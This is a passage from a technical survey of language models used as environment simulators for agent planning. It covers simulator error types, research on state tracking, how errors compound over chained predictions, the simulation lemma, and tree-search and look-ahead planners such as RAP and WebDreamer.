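
An invented obstacle is particularly harmful in planning because the agent may never find out about it. If the simulator wrongly predicts that the environment will refuse an action, the agent chooses another and doesn't see what the first would have done. The agent can discover a wrong prediction of success by trying the action and seeing it fail.

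Liu and colleagues don't count how often this happens. It was rare in GlobeBench, where the models predicted an error for only about 1% of the actions that succeeded. They made the opposite mistake, predicting success for an action that failed, 6.6% of the time. GlobeBench prompts include the environment's responses to earlier actions, which may discourage a model from making up new rules, but the two benchmarks also tested different models.

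A tester can detect inventions with pairs of nearly identical actions, one that succeeds and one that fails. GlobeBench creates failing actions by replacing a real file or record name with a plausible one that doesn't exist. A simulator that invents obstacles will reject the valid action, and one that accepts everything will accept the invalid one too. The test needs many valid and many invalid actions. Of the 112 GlobeBench items that test whether errors occur when they should, 98 have an error as the correct answer, so they are a weak test for invented obstacles.

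### Wrong totals and quotas

In one GlobeBench game, the player had used up the crafting quota in earlier turns. When the player tried to craft again, Qwen 3.8 Max predicted "Crafted one charge for banana (2/2)", but the game replied "banana is full; crafting quota exceeded". Thirteen of the twenty models got this item right.

Saban and colleagues describe the error as ignoring a limit set eleven turns earlier. But the "(2/2)" could also mean that Qwen had the limit right and missed one of the earlier charges. The two explanations call for different fixes. The answer is consistent with both, but asking the model separately for the limit and for the number of charges used so far would show which is correct.

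Some wrong totals seem to come from answering too quickly. On one item that required a weighted sum, GPT-5.5 gave 502 after writing only 124 tokens, including its reasoning. Qwen-AgentWorld, a smaller model trained as a simulator, wrote 6,544 tokens and got the correct answer, 599. On another item, GPT-6 Astra answered 57 instead of 59 after 9 tokens, while Grok 4.6 answered correctly after 810. However, GPT-6 Astra passed 60 of the 73 items of that kind, and its correct answers were just as short.

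Errors in totals are the easiest to detect because a program can do the sum. The tester can keep the total in code and compare it with the simulator's after each update. The first update where they differ shows whether the model misread an amount, skipped an entry or added wrongly.

### Lost hidden state

A value is harder to track if the environment never displays it, like the capability in GlobeBench's access-control audits. Besides setting how many votes each sponsor of a request has, the capability decides the current state of the resource that the request would change:

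state number = (capability + revision) mod 4

Here "mod 4" means the remainder after dividing by 4. State 1 is "active" and state 2 is "suspended". In one audit, the revision number was 60 and the first request required the resource to be active. The request also needed five votes. GPT-6 Astra worked out the true capability, but Grok 4.6 did not:

| | GPT-6 Astra (correct) | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
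| Capability | 89 | 262 |
| Votes of the three sponsors | 1, 3 and 1 | 4, 1 and 4 |
| Total votes | 5 | 9 |
| State | (89 + 60) mod 4 = 1, active | (262 + 60) mod 4 = 2, suspended |
| Decision | allowed | denied |

Everything in Grok's column follows correctly from 262, so a reader who checked only the formulas would find no mistake. The denial also comes with a sensible reason.

Across all 76 audits of this kind, Grok's state matched its own reported capability in 92% of requests, but the capability was right in only 4%. When the capability was wrong, it equalled an earlier true value of the same resource 31% of the time, compared with about 7% if the errors were random. So Grok's errors came partly from keeping old values and missing later updates. This doesn't explain the value 262, which the resource never had.

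Models also differ in how well they apply the rules. When Grok and three other strong models had the state right, they made the correct decision 61% to 91% of the time, depending on the model, and GPT-6 Astra did so more than 99% of the time. These differences are much smaller than the differences in how well models track the state.

When the prompt requires the simulator to report the hidden value with its answer, a program can apply the rules to that value. If the rest of the answer follows from it, the model only tracked the value incorrectly. If it doesn't, the model also misapplied the rules. Rerunning the item with the true value in the prompt confirms the diagnosis.

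### A correct reply over a wrong state

On the EnvSimBench call that checks a one-time password, six of the seven models predicted the tool's reply exactly, but none predicted the state exactly. Three of those six, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5, did not update what appears to be the flag marking the user as verified. An agent that read the reply would carry on, and a later step that depended on the flag could fail even though the user had entered the right password.

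Liu and colleagues report that on calls with three or more changes, 50% to 64% of the wrong states from DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came with an exactly correct reply. Their breakdown by number of changes suggests that the share is higher. For calls with three to six changes, it works out to 61% for Gemini, 70% for GPT-5.4, 75% for DeepSeek and 79% for GLM-5, and there are too few longer calls to bring all four into the reported range. Some of these errors are harmless, such as a wrong clock time.

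The reply is probably easier to predict than the state because it is often a fixed sentence in the tool's code with a name or number filled in. A model can copy that sentence without working out what else the code does. On calls with five changes, GLM-5 got the reply right 90% of the time and the state right 2% of the time.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 rarely showed this pattern, because they often gave the reply in the wrong format. Liu and colleagues suggest that these two models may therefore be safer in systems that treat a mismatched reply as a warning. But detecting a mismatch requires the real reply, which an agent planning ahead doesn't have. The warning would also be unreliable, since for failed calls Claude's replies usually mismatched even though its predicted state was always right.

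A more useful check is to follow each action with a request to read the affected records. A program can then compare the simulator's response with the changes it listed earlier. This finds contradictions, but errors that the simulator repeats consistently, like the invented Sony figures, require an occasional comparison with the real system.

### Format errors that look like simulation errors

Formatting errors can lower a simulator's score even when it simulates the environment correctly. On state-changing calls in EnvSimBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted the exact reply 12% of the time with reasoning off and 61% with reasoning on, but its accuracy on the state rose only from 17% to 20%. Most of the improvement in the replies therefore had little to do with simulating the tools better.

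Testers still have to read the failures before dismissing them. In one case, Claude left out the structure around its reply, as it often did, but it also replied "Workout scheduled successfully" when the real call had failed. Some GlobeBench cases are harder to classify. GPT-6 Astra once gave the correct counts as a set of labelled values when the environment returned a sorted list. A program expecting a list might crash on this answer, but a planner that read it would not be misled.

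*MEMWM* tests which scores separate harmless differences from real errors. It alters true next states from household, science and shopping environments in known ways. Some alterations change only the wording or layout, and others swap objects, places or prices. All three scores in the table run from 0 to 1.

| Alteration | Exact match | Word overlap | Comparison of extracted facts |
|---|---|---|---|
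| Different wording or layout | 0 | not given | 1.00 |
| Swapped object, place or entity | 0 | 0.93 | 0.15 |

Exact match treats the two kinds of alteration alike, and word overlap stays high even for the swaps. Comparing extracted facts clearly separates the two kinds, but the same researchers designed both the alterations and the score, so the test favours their method.

A person also judged 200 real predictions without seeing any scores, and word overlap did better here. Given a random faithful prediction and a random unfaithful one, word overlap ranks the faithful one higher 98% of the time for the household tasks and 89% for shopping. The figures for extracted facts are over 99% and 95%. Word overlap is a reasonable rough filter for ordinary errors, but it is weakest when a prediction copies a long page and changes one important detail.

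Extracting facts can itself introduce errors. An early version of the *MEMWM* score used only a small language model to list the facts in each science prediction. The model sometimes turned a deliberately corrupted prediction back into the correct facts, so the prediction received a perfect score. A later version used fixed rules for the common sentence patterns and the language model only for the rest. With this version, no corrupted prediction in a sample of 64 scored above 0.25.

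### Why tracking gets harder as histories grow

Research on small tracking puzzles may explain why models lose track of totals and hidden values. Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, networks that pass text through a fixed number of layers. If each update depends on the previous one, the model may need more steps than its layers allow. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, summarise theoretical work showing that a transformer can get around this limit by writing out intermediate results, which then serve as its memory.

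Their experiments show the effect. Three people stand in a line and swap places up to ten times, and the model must say whether one person is now to the left or right of another. Guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each number of swaps tested, with 50 puzzles per number.

| Model | 0 swaps | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 95 | 54 | 48 | 45 | 53 |
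| Llama 3 70B | 100 | 82 | 54 | 66 | 52 |
| Llama 3 70B, told to write out its reasoning | 96 | 86 | 88 | 90 | 84 |
| GPT-4o | 90 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Llama 3 70B fell to near chance after two swaps without written reasoning, but scored between 72% and 90% after one to ten swaps when it reasoned in writing. GPT-4o had no trouble with or without written reasoning, so ten updates to such a small state were too easy for the best models of 2024.

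*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examines how models track objects internally. Its puzzles describe seven boxes and their contents, list operations such as putting a watch into Box 1 or removing a jar from Box 2, and then ask what one box contains. Tang, Zhao and colleagues trained *probes*, small classifiers that try to read a particular fact from a model's internal activity.

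CodeLlama-13B seems to wait until the question makes clear which box matters, then gather the relevant facts from the whole text at once, rather than keep a running record of every box as it reads. With such a record, a probe at the end of the text should be able to find where each object is. For objects mentioned in the text, such probes were right less than 30% of the time, where guessing would give 12%. Probes that predicted only whether an object was in the box named in the question were right almost 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

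When a model removes an object from a box, it attaches a marker that suppresses the object as an answer for every box, instead of only that one. This could make a model leave out an object that is no longer in one box but is in another. Tang and colleagues predicted several kinds of failure from this mechanism and confirmed them. Switching off the marker fixed some of these failures.

Gathering facts this way is enough when the answer appears in the text, as "watch" does in "Put the watch into Box 1". It is not enough for the ore in the depot example, because 70 never appears in the log and the model has to calculate it. This fits the GlobeBench results, where models found single facts from far back in the history about as well as recent ones but rarely got a value right when many updates had changed it.

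Accuracy can also fall as the number of states grows. *Scaling Laws for State Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Li, Raman and colleagues, 2025) generally found this pattern in randomly generated systems of states and actions. But the largest model tested had only 1.5 billion parameters, and the models were probably matching simple patterns rather than tracking the state.

None of these studies tests a current model that reasons at length before answering. The largest model Tang and colleagues studied was Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, and it had to complete the sentence immediately. Models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning have the memory the theory requires, but we don't know whether they use the same internal shortcuts.

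Evidence from newer models suggests that written reasoning is necessary but not enough. Most general-purpose models in GlobeBench lost track of the capability, even though all of them ran with high reasoning settings. On the 952 items with long histories and wide effects, Grok 4.6 typically wrote about 40,000 tokens per item and passed 47, while GPT-6 Astra typically wrote about 8,000 and passed 319. Some models also stop too early. When GPT-6 Sol declined to answer the hardest audits, it had typically written about 1,300 tokens of reasoning, whereas Astra typically wrote nearly 29,000.

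Limits on tracking can't explain the EnvSimBench failures either, because every prompt contained the full current state. The models had no history to track, but they still left out log entries and invented obstacles.

### A diagnostic procedure

Someone who wants to use a prompted simulator in a new environment can tell most of these errors apart with three tests, changing one thing at a time.

1. **Supply the true state.** Record about a hundred real transitions, including some failed actions, and put the full state and the rules in every prompt. Score the predicted changes separately from the reply, and ignore clock times and generated names. Any remaining errors come from predicting the transition itself, so the likely causes are missed side effects, inventions and arithmetic.

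2. **Vary the number of changes.** Keep supplying the true state, and compare actions that change one, two, four and eight things. Test repetitive changes, such as blocking ten dates in a row, separately from changes that each need their own calculation, because the repetitive ones are much easier. Use about a hundred samples at each level. With 25 samples, a score near 70% could be off by about 18 points in either direction.

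3. **Vary the history length.** Remove the state from the prompt and supply the history in its place. First lengthen it with actions that have nothing to do with the value in question, such as reading unrelated files. Then lengthen it with actions that change the value. Use the same kind of question throughout, so that a harder question isn't mistaken for an effect of distance. If accuracy falls with the unrelated actions, the simulator has trouble finding old facts. If it falls only when the value keeps changing, the simulator can find facts but can't keep a running total, and an ordinary program should keep the total for it.

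## How errors grow when predictions are chained

In a rollout, each prediction starts from the one before. Wang and colleagues did not run rollouts, because they supplied the true state before every prediction. GPT-4's best accuracy on steps where something changed was 59.9%, and from this they calculated that accuracy would fall to 0.599¹⁰, or about 0.6%, after ten steps.

### The arithmetic of ten steps

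The calculation concerns S(k), the share of rollouts that are still entirely correct after k steps. A share p₁ of rollouts gets step 1 right, a share p₂ of those also gets step 2 right, and so on:

S(k) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

This formula always holds. It turns into Wang and colleagues' estimate if every p has the same value, because then S(k) = pᵏ.

A simulator needs about 99% accuracy at each step to get ten steps right 90% of the time, because 0.9^(1/10) is about 0.99. The table also gives the *horizon length*. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the first step at which the share of runs with no errors so far drops below a threshold, usually one half.

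| Accuracy per step | Correct after 3 steps | After 5 | After 10 | Horizon length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59.9% | 21% | 8% | 0.6% | 2 |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 7 |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 14 |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 69 |

Few prompted models come near the bottom row. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 95.6% on games with complete formal rules, one of the best single-step results so far. At that accuracy, 64% of ten-step rollouts would be correct.

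### Where the estimate is too low

Wang and colleagues' figure assumes that all ten steps change something. If only three do, and the simulator always recognises that the other seven change nothing, accuracy over the ten steps is 0.599³, or 21%. The models tested in EnvSimBench recognised nearly all such static steps, but GPT-4 got only 63.5% of them right with the prompt that gave the 59.9% figure.

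The calculation also assumes that every step is equally hard. Suppose half of all plans consist of easy steps, which the simulator predicts with 95% accuracy, and the other half consist of hard steps, which it predicts with 24.8% accuracy. The average is still 59.9%, but about 30% of ten-step rollouts are entirely correct, nearly all of them from the easy plans. GPT-4's errors did cluster around temperatures, timers and other values that need calculation.

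Some wrong states become right again. If a simulator wrongly predicts that a door is open and the agent then closes it, the error is gone. Suppose a wrong state has a 20% chance of being corrected at each step. The chance that the final state is right then settles at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.401), or about 33%, instead of falling towards zero. Errors in totals aren't corrected this way. If the simulator leaves out the income in the depot example, its forecast is 50 ore too low after 5 seconds, 100 after 10 and 150 after 15.

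On Grid-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted 13% of final states correctly after 64 events. If its errors had been independent and had stayed at the one-event rate, it would have predicted 4% correctly.

### Where the estimate is too high

A model can also become less accurate as the rollout goes on. *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested this with a very simple environment, a *finite-state machine*. The rollout is zero-shot, and the prompt lists every rule, such as "from cat, on action red, go to desk". Each turn, the model receives one action and reports the new state, from which the next turn starts.

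Samiei and colleagues measured *turn accuracy*, which is how often the model applied the rule correctly to its own previous state, even if that state was wrong. It should stay level, because a lookup from the wrong state is no harder than a lookup from the right one. In the smaller models it fell as the rollout went on, which they attribute to the model's own mistakes building up in the prompt. This decline doesn't affect S(k), which stops counting at the first error, but it makes recovery less likely and pushes the rollout further from the truth.

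The same experiments show that a prompted model can chain many predictions when each one is easy. Gemini 2.5 Flash made no errors over 50 steps on a machine with 40 states and 2 actions, where each state has only two rules to choose from. With 2 states and 40 actions, also 80 rules in total, its accuracy fell to about 50% by the end, roughly what guessing between the two states would give. Samiei and colleagues think the model had trouble finding the right rule among 40 similar ones. Accuracy also collapsed when they gave a model two actions per turn, but largely recovered when the model could reason in writing and note the intermediate state.

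### The simulation lemma

The arithmetic above treats each state as simply right or wrong. Planning depends on how far a plan's predicted value can be from its real value. The *simulation lemma*, a result from reinforcement learning, bounds this difference. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in 2002, and Lobel and Parr (2024) restate and improve it in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*.

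Suppose that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and that a discount γ makes later rewards count for less. The total value of a plan is then at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. Let e be the simulator's error per step, measured as *total variation*, the largest gap between the probability that the simulator gives to any event and the event's real probability. If the environment always responds in the same way, e is just the chance that the prediction is wrong. If the simulator also knows the rewards, then for any fixed policy:

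|V − V̂| ≤ γe / (1 − γ)²

Here V is the policy's real value and V̂ is its value in the simulator. A wrong next state can change the value by at most all the reward that would have followed, which is up to γ/(1 − γ), so an error with probability e changes the expected value by up to γe/(1 − γ). Errors can happen at every step, and summing over the discounted steps multiplies this bound by 1/(1 − γ).

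With e = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 0.9 × 0.05 / 0.01 = 4.5, out of a possible 10. So a simulator that is 95% accurate at every step could misjudge a plan's value by almost half the scale.

The limit grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), which is called the effective horizon. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this as the reason some methods keep their rollouts to fewer than about ten steps. Errors in the predicted reward matter less, because their effect grows only in proportion to the effective horizon.

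For long horizons, the original limit is too loose to be useful. Its proof lets the simulator go wrong by another 5% at every step, even after the errors add up to more than 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the real and simulated futures still have in common, which after t steps is at least (1 − e)ᵗ. This is the same formula as pᵏ, but it doesn't need independent errors, because e limits the error from every state. Their limit is:

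|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e))

The table compares the two for e = 0.05.

| Discount γ | Largest possible value | Original limit | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 19 | 9.7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 495 | 83.2 |

Lobel and Parr also prove that no smaller limit is possible, by giving a case that reaches it. In the real environment, the agent stays in a good state forever and earns 1 at each step. In the simulator, the agent has a 5% chance at each step of moving to a state that earns nothing and that it can never leave. In a strategy game, the equivalent would be a simulator with a 5% chance each turn of wrongly predicting that the base is destroyed.

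A planner that picks its policy in the simulator can end up with one whose value falls short of the best policy's by up to twice the value error, or 6.2 out of 10 in the first row. Real losses may be much smaller. The lemma uses the worst error over all states, while benchmarks report the average over recorded states. The lemma also counts a state as wrong even if only the colour of a wall is wrong.

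### Whole tasks with fine-tuned simulators

The most direct test of a long rollout is whether a plan made in the simulator works in the real environment. *From Word to World* (Li et al.) tests this by having an agent play a task entirely inside the simulator, then replaying its actions in the real game. The *consistency ratio* is the success rate of these replays divided by the agent's success rate when it plays in the real game from the start. For example, the GPT-4o agent succeeded on 58.0% of real ALFWorld household tasks, and its replayed actions succeeded on 57.4%, for a ratio of 0.99.

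The table gives averages over seven agents. In each cell, the first number is for a simulator built on Qwen2.5-7B and the second is for one built on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Environment | Exact next-step accuracy, % | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household) | 99.9 / 99.7 | 0.96 / 0.98 |
| SciWorld (science) | 98.6 / 98.6 | 0.91 / 0.89 |
| TextWorld (text adventure) | 70.6 / 70.5 | 0.92 / 0.88 |
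| WebShop (web shopping) | 79.1 / 77.2 | 0.67 / 0.76 |

In TextWorld, pᵏ can be a misleading guide to whether plans will work. With 70.6% of steps predicted word for word, only 3% of ten-step rollouts would match the real game exactly, yet about nine in ten plans made in the simulator worked. Most of the mismatches were probably harmless differences in wording. The tasks were also easy, since the agents solved over 99% of them in the real game.

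In WebShop, the simulator had to invent search results, and an agent that chooses an invented product can't buy it in the real store. When Li and colleagues started the rollouts from real search results, the ratio for the GPT-4o agent rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. They report this fix for only one agent.

The ratio can also hide errors. In SciWorld, the GPT-4 Turbo agent succeeded on 50% of tasks inside the Qwen simulator, but only 37% of its plans worked when replayed in the real game. The ratio was still 0.99, because the agent also succeeded on 37% of tasks when playing directly in the real game.

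Li and colleagues fine-tuned these simulators on at least 40,000 recorded sessions per environment and did not run rollouts with prompted models. Their results show that a fairly small language model can sustain a long rollout in these games, so neither the format nor the length makes this impossible, but they don't show that a prompted model can do it. The paper's zero-shot models predicted between 13% and 65% of next steps exactly in ALFWorld and SciWorld, and nobody replayed those models' plans.

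*Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (Deshpande, 2026) comes a little closer to the zero-shot case. Deshpande trained two simulators on recorded tool use, then ran them on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and a set of simulated phone apps, none of which were in the training data. Programs checked each response against the state.

| Simulator | Checks passed, turns up to 5 | Checks passed, after turn 25 |
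|---|---|---|
| SDAR-8B | 96.8% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.1% | 89.4% |

In both simulators the failure rate rose more than two and a half times. Part of the rise may come from the tasks, since only long episodes reach turn 25 and those may be harder. But the prompts also gave the simulators a lot of help. For the household tasks, each prompt listed the agent's current location, what it was carrying and the known contents of each container. Without this information, the failure rate would probably have risen faster.

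In one of Deshpande's examples, the simulator let the agent pick up the same thermometer three times in 17 turns. In another, one early error led the simulator to answer every later attempt at the same call with a timeout, much like the self-inflicted decline Samiei and colleagues found. A language model that judged 50 long rollouts in the phone apps still rated their coherence at 4.6 and 4.7 out of 5, so such ratings are a poor way to detect drift.

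### Rollouts of prompted frontier models

Few researchers have published rollouts of zero-shot frontier models. The clearest are in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested two GPT-6 models on Diplomacy. In this board game, seven players write secret orders for their armies and fleets, and all the orders take effect at once. The models predicted five rounds in a row, either starting each round from the true board or continuing from their own predictions.

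Almost no predicted board was entirely correct after five rounds, so the table gives an F1 score (in percent) for matching each unit's owner, type and location in the fifth round.

| Model | All players' orders given: true board / own predictions | Only the agent's orders given: true board / own predictions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol | 96.4 / 83.4 | 86.6 / 53.9 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 91.7 / 65.7 | 85.9 / 52.8 |
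| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 97.9 / 94.1 | 86.5 / 55.4 |

When the models knew every order, the rules of the game determined the next board, and training made a large difference. GPT-6-Sol lost 13 points when it continued from its own predictions, while the much smaller fine-tuned model lost about 4. GPT-6-Sol had predicted 40.5% of whole boards correctly on single steps. By the arithmetic above, about 1% would be correct after five rounds, which fits the near absence of perfect boards.

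Without the other players' orders, which a real player doesn't know, all three models fell to about 54%, and training barely helped. Even from the true board, they scored only about five points above the 81.5% that comes from predicting no change on a single step. The errors compound here because each round adds another set of guesses about six opponents, as with the hidden enemies in StarCraft II.

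Ni and colleagues also ran a replay test like Li and colleagues'. When GPT-6-Sol had only the agent's orders, the agent reached its goal more often in the simulation than in the real game. But when the researchers replayed the plans from the simulation in the real game, those plans succeeded far less often than plans made in the real game.

Chen and colleagues also rolled out prompted models in the six small worlds of *World Agent*. Without feedback, the score on changed fields fell over the course of a rollout from 0.68 to 0.44 when the prompt contained detailed rules, and from 0.27 to 0.04 when it described the rules only in general terms. With the general descriptions and the true outcome shown after each action, the score fell only from 0.43 to 0.39. This feedback both reset the state and gave the models evidence about the missing rules, but if the main benefit had come from learning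 the rules, the score should have risen.

Another part of *World Agent* tests whether a model can keep a world running when a program stores the state. The model reads a story in instalments and uses tools to make each event happen, including steps that the story only implies, such as a courier handing over a card before a guard can open a gate with it. Scores still fell from one instalment to the next at every difficulty level. The models were weakest at getting the causal relations between events right. They met 68% of the causal requirements when the program supplied object types, objects and their abilities, and 36% when it supplied only a map. Storing the state outside the model removes the memory problem, but a missed event can still make later ones wrong.

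The probes in *R-WoM* also seem to show compounding, but they are weaker evidence. Three models picked the real next screen out of two candidates 77% to 86% of the time, while only 50% to 65% of the plans they wrote matched the correct procedure. These scores aren't comparable, because guessing would score 50% on the screens and much less on a written plan. The plan test also had only 40 tasks, and the models wrote lists of actions without predicting the states in between. With the relevant tutorial in the prompt, 85% to 95% of the plans matched, so the models mostly lacked knowledge of the particular software.

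### Short horizons and real observations

The usual remedy is to plan only a few steps ahead before returning to a real observation. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that shortening the planning window reduces compounding errors more than making individual predictions look better. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) also recommends returning regularly to observed evidence, but adds that no known remedy eliminates the problem.

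A short window reduces the worst-case error. With e = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the simulator's error can reach 31% of the largest possible value over an unlimited horizon. It can reach 16% of the value available in the first ten steps, and 5% of the value available in the first three.

But three steps cover only 27% of the total discounted value. The planner estimates the rest by scoring the state where the rollout stops, and that score can be wrong too. In the earlier example, a raid arrives after 20 seconds, or four steps of 5 seconds. A planner that looks two steps ahead would order the depot first and lose the base, unless its scoring rule favoured turrets.

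The best number of steps to look ahead therefore depends on the simulator. In *R-WoM*'s tests on computer and web tasks, a planner whose simulator had no tutorials in its prompt gained little from looking further ahead and did worse beyond two steps. With tutorials, success peaked at about three steps.

Predicting further ahead in one step also shortens the chain, but prompted models don't do this reliably. Chen and colleagues asked models to predict the state of a world 48 time units ahead, and the average score was about 0.15. Ni and colleagues compared hour-by-hour forecasts of betting-market prices with a single forecast for the whole 24 hours. The single forecast was better for their fine-tuned models, but GPT-6-Luna predicted the direction of the price correctly 36% of the time with the single forecast and 57% hour by hour. The hourly version also received real trading data along the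 way, which may explain why GPT-6-Luna did better with it.

A real observation corrects only the parts of the predicted state that it shows. An agent can take reversible steps one at a time and check each result, but it can't check the result of submitting an order before it submits. It therefore makes sense for the agent to read the basket, price and address from the real page first, and to predict only the result of the final click.

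## Planning methods that query a language model for outcomes

A planner can use a simulator to search many steps ahead or to look one step ahead before each action. Researchers have tried both with prompted language models. Searching many steps ahead requires much more accurate predictions and many more calls to the model.

### Tree search with one model in two roles

Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) introduced Reasoning via Planning (RAP) in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*. RAP uses one language model both to propose actions and to predict their results. It plans with *Monte Carlo tree search*, an algorithm that builds a tree of possible futures and mostly explores the branches that have scored well so far. They tested RAP on Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks.

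Suppose block C sits on block A, and block B stands beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The hand holds one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it, so the first move must be either lifting C off A or picking up B. The shortest plan takes six moves. The hand lifts C, puts it on the table, picks up B, stacks it on C, picks up A and stacks it on B.

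Each iteration of the search has four phases:

1. *Selection.* The algorithm starts at the current state and follows the most promising moves down the tree until it reaches a state it has not yet explored. This takes only arithmetic.
2. *Expansion.* For each move available in that state, the model predicts the state that would follow. After lifting C off A, it should report that the hand holds C and that nothing is on top of A.
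3. *Simulation.* From there, the algorithm plays on to the end of the plan. At each step it takes the move with the best immediate reward, and the model predicts the result. If the hand has picked up B, it will next stack B on C, because that meets half of the goal.
4. *Back-propagation.* The algorithm uses the rewards along the path to update its estimate of every move on it. This is also just arithmetic.

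The greedy choice in the simulation phase is a trap, because A is now under two blocks and the hand can't finish the tower within six moves. The selection rule is what gets the search out of it. In state s, the algorithm picks the move a with the highest value of:

Q(s, a) + w √( ln N(s) / N(s') )

Q is the estimated reward of the move, N(s) is the number of visits to the current state, N(s') is the number of visits to the state the move leads to, and w sets how much the search favours rarely tried moves.

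For simplicity, let a path's reward be the number of goal conditions met at the end, and let w be 1. Suppose picking up B has scored 1 on each of nine tries, while lifting C scored 0 on its only try because the hand then put C on top of B. Picking up B now has a value of 1 + √(ln 10 / 9), or 1.51. Lifting C has a value of 0 + √(ln 10 / 1), or 1.52, so the eleventh iteration tries it again and can find the right plan, which a search that stopped after ten iterations would have missed.

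In RAP, each step's reward depends on the probability the model assigns to the action and on how many goal conditions the predicted state meets. The puzzle's rules determine which moves are valid in that state. If the predicted state omits that A is clear after the hand lifts C, the search never tries "pick up A", and the tree contains no plan that works.

### RAP's results in 2023

Hao and colleagues compared RAP with asking a model to write the whole plan directly. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, grouped by the length of the shortest solution.

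| Method | 2 moves (30 puzzles) | 4 moves (57) | 6 moves (114) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, one plan | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| LLaMA-33B, best of ten plans | 23 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4, one plan | 50 | 63 | 40 |
| LLaMA-33B with RAP, 10 iterations | 100 | 86 | 26 |
| LLaMA-33B with RAP, 20 iterations | 100 | 88 | 42 |

A weak model with search solved more puzzles than the much stronger GPT-4 did without it, although their success rates were almost equal on six-move puzzles. Some of the gain probably came from the list of valid moves, which the models that wrote plans directly did not get. On the full benchmark, in a version where the worked examples did not indicate the solution's length, Llama 2 70B solved 51% of puzzles with RAP and 5% without it. RAP's success rate on twelve-move puzzles was 9%.

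These results are mostly of historical interest now. *Chain-in-Tree* (2025) reran RAP with Claude models, but replaced part of the reward because Anthropic's interface doesn't return the probability of each word. Its sample was too small to show how well the method plans with a newer model. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) also searched Blocksworld with a language model. Splitting each step into separate model calls made the results worse, probably because each extra call could introduce a mistake.

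### Looking one click ahead

Gu and colleagues built WebDreamer, an agent that operates websites using a short look-ahead. At each step, it samples several candidate actions and uses a second prompt to remove the clearly irrelevant ones. The simulator then describes what would appear, disappear or change on the page after each remaining action.

Using another prompt, a language model scores each imagined result as complete (1), on the right track (0.5) or wrong (0), and the agent averages the scores over several simulations. The prompt states that the predicted changes may be wrong and instructs the model to treat unreasonable ones as probable failures. In one example, an agent shopping for a disk could click "Office Products", click "Electronics" or type "Disk" into a text box. "Electronics" scored highest, at 0.8, so the agent clicked it.

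The table compares WebDreamer, with GPT-4o in every role, against two other agents. One is a reactive agent, which acts without looking ahead, and the other searches by clicking through the site itself. VisualWebArena runs its own copies of three sites, while the other two benchmarks use real websites.

| | Reactive | Search on the site | WebDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena, 233 tasks, % solved | 17.6 | 26.2 | 23.6 |
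| Online-Mind2Web, 100 tasks, % solved | 26.0 | not feasible | 37.0 |
| Mind2Web-Live, 104 tasks, % solved | 20.2 | not feasible | 25.0 |
| Seconds per shopping task (VisualWebArena) | 88 | 786 | 179 |
| Actions per shopping task (VisualWebArena) | 4.5 | 11.4 | 4.5 |

WebDreamer beat the reactive agent on all three benchmarks, but the samples are small. On Mind2Web-Live, it completed only five more tasks. On Online-Mind2Web, it gained 11 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −2 to 24 points if the two runs are treated as independent.

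Searching on the site itself did slightly better than WebDreamer where it was possible. To return to an earlier page, an agent that searches this way resets the whole site and repeats its earlier clicks. It cannot reset a real shop after placing an order, and the repeated clicks can fail even on a test copy. In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that a page's buttons can have new identification numbers after the page reloads, so a sequence of clicks that worked during the search may fail when the agent carries it out.

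WebDreamer worked best with a horizon of one step. With two or three steps, it did worse but still beat the reactive agent. In longer rollouts, the model also has to predict the agent's next actions, and it tended to predict helpful ones that weren't available on the predicted page. The simulated outcomes of good and bad clicks then all looked promising, so the scorer had difficulty telling them apart.

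### Picking the right next page

Before building their own web agent, Chae and colleagues tested whether prompted models could predict the result of an action on a web page. They recorded people carrying out 100 instructions on test websites. Each model was given the current page and the correct action, and had to choose between the real next page and the most similar-looking other page from the same session. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 54.75% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and people did far better.

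They also asked the models to pick the correct action from ten. The models averaged 49% without seeing the real page that each action led to. GPT-4o scored 53% without these pages and 73% with them. The models could therefore make good use of accurate predictions but didn't seem able to produce them.

The matching test in *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* gave a similar result for GPT-4o. Using its written predictions, the judge picked the correct page out of two 49.4% of the time. The figure was 62.9% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B, also without extra training, and 80.8% for a version of Qwen3-8B trained on this matching task, so model size doesn't explain these scores.

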